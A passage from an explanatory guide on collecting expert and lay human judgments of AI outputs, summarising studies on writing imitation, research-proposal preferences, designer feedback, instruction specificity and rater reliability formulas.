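Experts do not always prefer human writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, imitate 50 famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from a prompt with 20 sample passages. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on that author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

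| Share of verdicts for the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The figures for prompted models are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. For trained writers judging quality, the ratio is 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. This ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Because those two odds are inverses, the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, which corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt 27% of the time and the human one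 73%, a preference of less than three to one.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report what seem to be the same writers' verdicts, this time with 131 lay readers, so their paper is not independent confirmation. They count the majority verdict of three writers for each pair, which raises the preference for human writing over prompted AI to 82.7%. The paper also adds the judges' reasons. Lay readers often said that an excerpt flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The writers gave longer reasons, pointed to particular lines, and sometimes independently cited the same image.

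The writers seem to have been reacting partly to the habits of AI prose. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more a prompted excerpt looked like AI, the less the writers liked it, while general readers did not mark such excerpts down. An expert panel's low opinion of one model's writing may therefore not apply to the next model if developers have trained those habits out of it.

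The writers agreed more about the quality of fine-tuned excerpts (kappa of 0.67) than of prompted ones (0.41). This is an exception to the pattern in other studies, where people agree less as AI work improves. The writers' verdicts split 58% to 42% overall, but they mostly agreed about which excerpt in each pair was better. For general readers, kappa was 0.08 and 0.12, so one reader's choice was a poor predictor of another's.

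A few weeks later, 21 of the writers learned that they had preferred some AI excerpts. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have favoured easier writing over more original writing. Others concluded that the effort and intention behind a text mattered more to them than they had thought. Readers may legitimately care who wrote a story, but that is separate from which text reads better. If a developer wants to assess both, it makes sense to collect blind judgments first.

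### Researchers judging research proposals

Experts may hardly agree at all about research ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged them, four to each question:

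1. Working alone, each researcher gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each set of three.
2. The four researchers formed two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion:

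| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 53% to 68%, comes from combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Overall agreement fell slightly with discussion alone, and the filter alone gave 59%. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion passed the filter, so the difference between 59% and 68% could be chance.

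If the difference is real, it comes from talking and not just from pooling two opinions. When Baig and colleagues averaged the scores that two partners had given before their discussion, agreement was 57%. The recorded discussions suggest what talking can correct. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work elsewhere | 23% |
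| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of expert disagreements about proposals come from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, and a short conversation can often resolve these. Others come from different expectations, which are disagreements about facts, though only an experiment could settle many of them. Only about a fifth come from experts weighing considerations differently, the cause closest to a difference in taste. These proportions depend on how a model classified the disagreements, but they suggest that much of the disagreement is not a matter of taste.

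### From noisy scores to a test

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher had reported strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. Because the scores were on a common scale, a pair could include proposals written for different questions. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the total to 92.

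They estimated human agreement with these answers in two ways. In 83% of comparisons, another researcher who had scored both proposals preferred the same one. Only 50 of the 92 pairs had such a researcher, because different people had often judged the two questions. For the main estimate, they therefore drew a score for each proposal separately, using only researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the answer, and checked whether the answer matched the higher-scoring proposal. Agreement was 77% across the 85 pairs that remained after they excluded ties.

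The second method probably understates agreement. If a generous researcher scores the worse proposal and a strict one scores the better, the worse proposal can get the higher score. The two figures also cover different pairs, so the difference in method may not explain all of the six-point gap. The 77% is also uncertain, because it varied from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were randomly dropped to meet the ten-pair limit.

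The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Baig and colleagues put the margin of error for each model at about 10 percentage points, so that score is barely distinguishable from guessing. The 19 models averaged 52%. If all of them had guessed independently, the top score would typically have been about 60%.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, it was right only 31% of the time. The instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did anyway. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 points, though only 18 pairs were of this kind.

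The gap between 60% and 77% is also less reliable than it looks. One researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers, so a model could lose points for not sharing that person's views. Without the four most frequent proposals, human agreement fell to about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, on 52 pairs. The researchers had also discussed the proposals, while each model worked alone, so the results suggest that the models did worse than researchers who had talked to a colleague.

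### What a filter for clear preferences removes

Confidence and score filters produce answers that other people are more likely to agree with, but they leave out the closest decisions. TASTE never pairs a proposal scored 5 with one scored 4, because the gap is only one point, yet a committee with money for one project may have to make that choice. The test contains 50 proposals, and the person who supplied the answer gave 42 of them a score of 1, 2 or 3, so it mostly measures whether a model can separate weak proposals from decent ones.

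Filtering can also remove disagreements about taste. If a set of story endings includes only pairs with a clear preference, it might contain many pairs in which one ending makes no sense and few in which readers are split between a reconciliation and an open ending. A judge could do well on that set and still be no help with the two stories about the sisters. The developer can keep the contested pairs as a separate set and report how the votes were split, instead of treating one side as correct.

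Counting every verdict can also mislead when judges hardly agree. In another part of the project, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Random verdicts would produce a tie even between excellent proposals and poor ones, so this result does not show that the AI and human proposals were equally good.

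### Votes, reasons and edits

A vote is quick to give but doesn't show what is wrong. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) had 21 designers at Apple respond to AI-made screens in four ways, for ten and a half minutes each. The researchers then turned every response into a pair of screens, one of which was supposed to be better. For written comments and notes attached to parts of the screen, a model applied the designer's suggestions, and the changed version counted as better. Six members of the research team judged a sample of pairs without knowing which screen was supposed to be better.

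| Feedback | Average time per response | Team chose the "better" screen |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two screens | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 1 minute 27 seconds | 57.3% |
| Notes attached to parts of the screen | 1 minute 13 seconds | 63.6% |
| Direct edits by the designer | 3 minutes 27 seconds | 76.1% |

The last column shows how useful each kind of response was as training data. It does not compare designers' skill fairly across the four methods, because the simple choices were between two screens that had already passed an automatic quality filter, while an edited screen was a designer's attempt to improve the original. The team's preferences matched the designers' simple choices no better than chance. When a model acted on written comments, the team preferred the original screen 43% of the time. Comments such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy" name a problem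 without saying how to fix it.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to improve a model that writes web pages. Notes and direct edits led to better pages than choices did, and notes worked best overall, even though the designers had produced six times as many choices. A model trained with the notes also beat GPT-5 in blind comparisons. The judges were again members of the research team, and the main experiment had only about 27 comparisons for each pair of models, so small differences between methods mean little.

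Asking people to choose between versions is still the right way to find out whether they prefer a new one, which comments cannot establish. Scores let a developer compare work done for different briefs, as in TASTE, but people use scales differently. The reasons people give reveal missing criteria. An edit shows what the person wanted instead, but it takes much more time.

### How specific an instruction has to be

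People can also direct the work before it is made. In another part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues had an AI agent, Muse Spark 1.1, create tests for AI research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds, using criticism from a model judge and the results of two solvers, Muse Spark itself and a weaker model, Muse Glimmer. The aim was to create valid tests that were hard to solve, so lower solver scores were better.

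In one of the tests, Rebuttal Bench, the task is to decide whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's objection. A person gave the agent either a one-sentence aim or a detailed specification with a selected list of sources. For comparison, the agent also made a test without human direction, choosing the subject itself.

| Solver | No direction | One sentence | Detailed specification and sources |
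|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer | 84 | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron | 80 | 81 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98 | 83.1 | 65.9 |

A single sentence of direction made little difference to three of the four solvers, while the detailed specification roughly halved Muse Spark's score. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 had no part in the revisions, so the agent must have found more than weaknesses specific to the models it was testing against. The effect was weaker on a second test, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 with one sentence of direction and 84.4 with the detailed specification.

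Instructions also helped when given partway through a run. On a third test, about finding errors in code that trains AI models, progress had stalled after five rounds. Li and colleagues then continued the run with and without three new human instructions, such as to use complete files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 with the instructions and 88.1 without them.

Each condition was a single run with ten tasks, so chance could account for some of the differences. The detailed version combined instructions with better sources, so their effects cannot be separated. Muse Spark also judged whether its own tests were valid, so some tests may be hard for bad reasons. Still, the effect on Rebuttal Bench was large enough to be good evidence that detail matters. For the bicycle shop, a page of notes with photographs of the workshop, a list of common repairs and two examples of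 pages the owner dislikes would probably work better than "make it feel like a local shop".

### Where feedback goes next

A comment improves only one page unless the developer changes something that affects later pages. The right change depends on what went wrong:

| What the owner says or does | What the developer changes |
|---|---|
| "We don't repair electric bikes." | The brief |
| "These all look like a bank." | The criteria |
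| Rejects a page that the judge called original | The graded examples in the judge's prompt |
| Makes several hundred choices that the judge often gets wrong | The judge itself, through retraining |

When a human reviewer's complaint applies to many pages, adding it to the brief may fix one page while the automated judge continues to reward the same fault elsewhere. Retraining the judge on a single complaint risks applying it too broadly, because it may be relevant only to that page.

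Graded examples do not always make an automated judge more accurate. In TASTE, adding examples of researchers' past ratings to the written criteria raised Kimi K3's accuracy from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Baig and colleagues found that models given examples often relied on shallow patterns, such as which techniques a researcher had liked before. Developers who change a judge should therefore test it on verdicts they did not use to make the change.

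### Cost, fatigue and a second opinion

Careful judgement takes a lot of time and money. In TASTE, each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every five questions. With four researchers and 45 questions, that comes to 90 hours, or about an hour for each pair in the final test. GDPval's expert comparisons took over an hour each. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality and $100 for ten of style.

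Votes from tired raters can be worse than no votes. Suppose that people prefer the new version of a story generator 60% of the time, but answer at random in the last quarter of a long session. The measured preference falls to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 57.5%, and detecting it takes about 350 votes instead of 195. About 260 of those 350 would be careful votes, which is more than the 195 needed without fatigue, so the developer would do better to end the sessions earlier. To detect fatigue, the developer can repeat a few early pairs near the end, with the sides swapped, and count how many verdicts change. Showing the pairs in random order also keeps tired votes from falling mainly on one system.

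Whether to buy a second opinion on the same item depends on what the developer wants to know. To judge a particular item, more raters help according to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which ρ is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing by AI models, uses this formula to plan its human ratings. In earlier data on drawings, one rater's reliability for creativity was 0.39, and eight raters together reached 0.84. Reaching at least 0.75 takes 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up, where ρ is one rater's reliability. If kappa is a rough guide to ρ, judging the quality of a prompted excerpt would take five of Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained writers (kappa 0.41) or 35 general readers (0.08). The five writers would therefore cost no more in total than the 35 readers, even at seven times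 the price per verdict. But no number of writers can replace general readers if the aim is to find out what general readers like.

To compare two generators, it is better to spread the votes over many pairs than to collect several on each, as long as new pairs are cheap. When new items are expensive, the most efficient number of raters for each is about

k = √(cost of an item / cost of a rating × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

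When designers' ratings have a ρ of 0.25, an item that costs as much as 12 ratings should have six raters. A landing page that needs a new client brief might cost that much. If the item costs a third as much as a rating, one rater is enough, as it would be for most pairs of AI-written stories.

These formulas assume that each rater's errors are independent across items. But a rater who likes dark pages will consistently favour them, so a few people who judge hundreds of pages each provide less evidence than the number of verdicts suggests. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset when the analysis accounted for such habits. For a developer who can afford 200 verdicts, 20 designers judging ten pairs each are therefore a better choice than two designers judging 100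 each.
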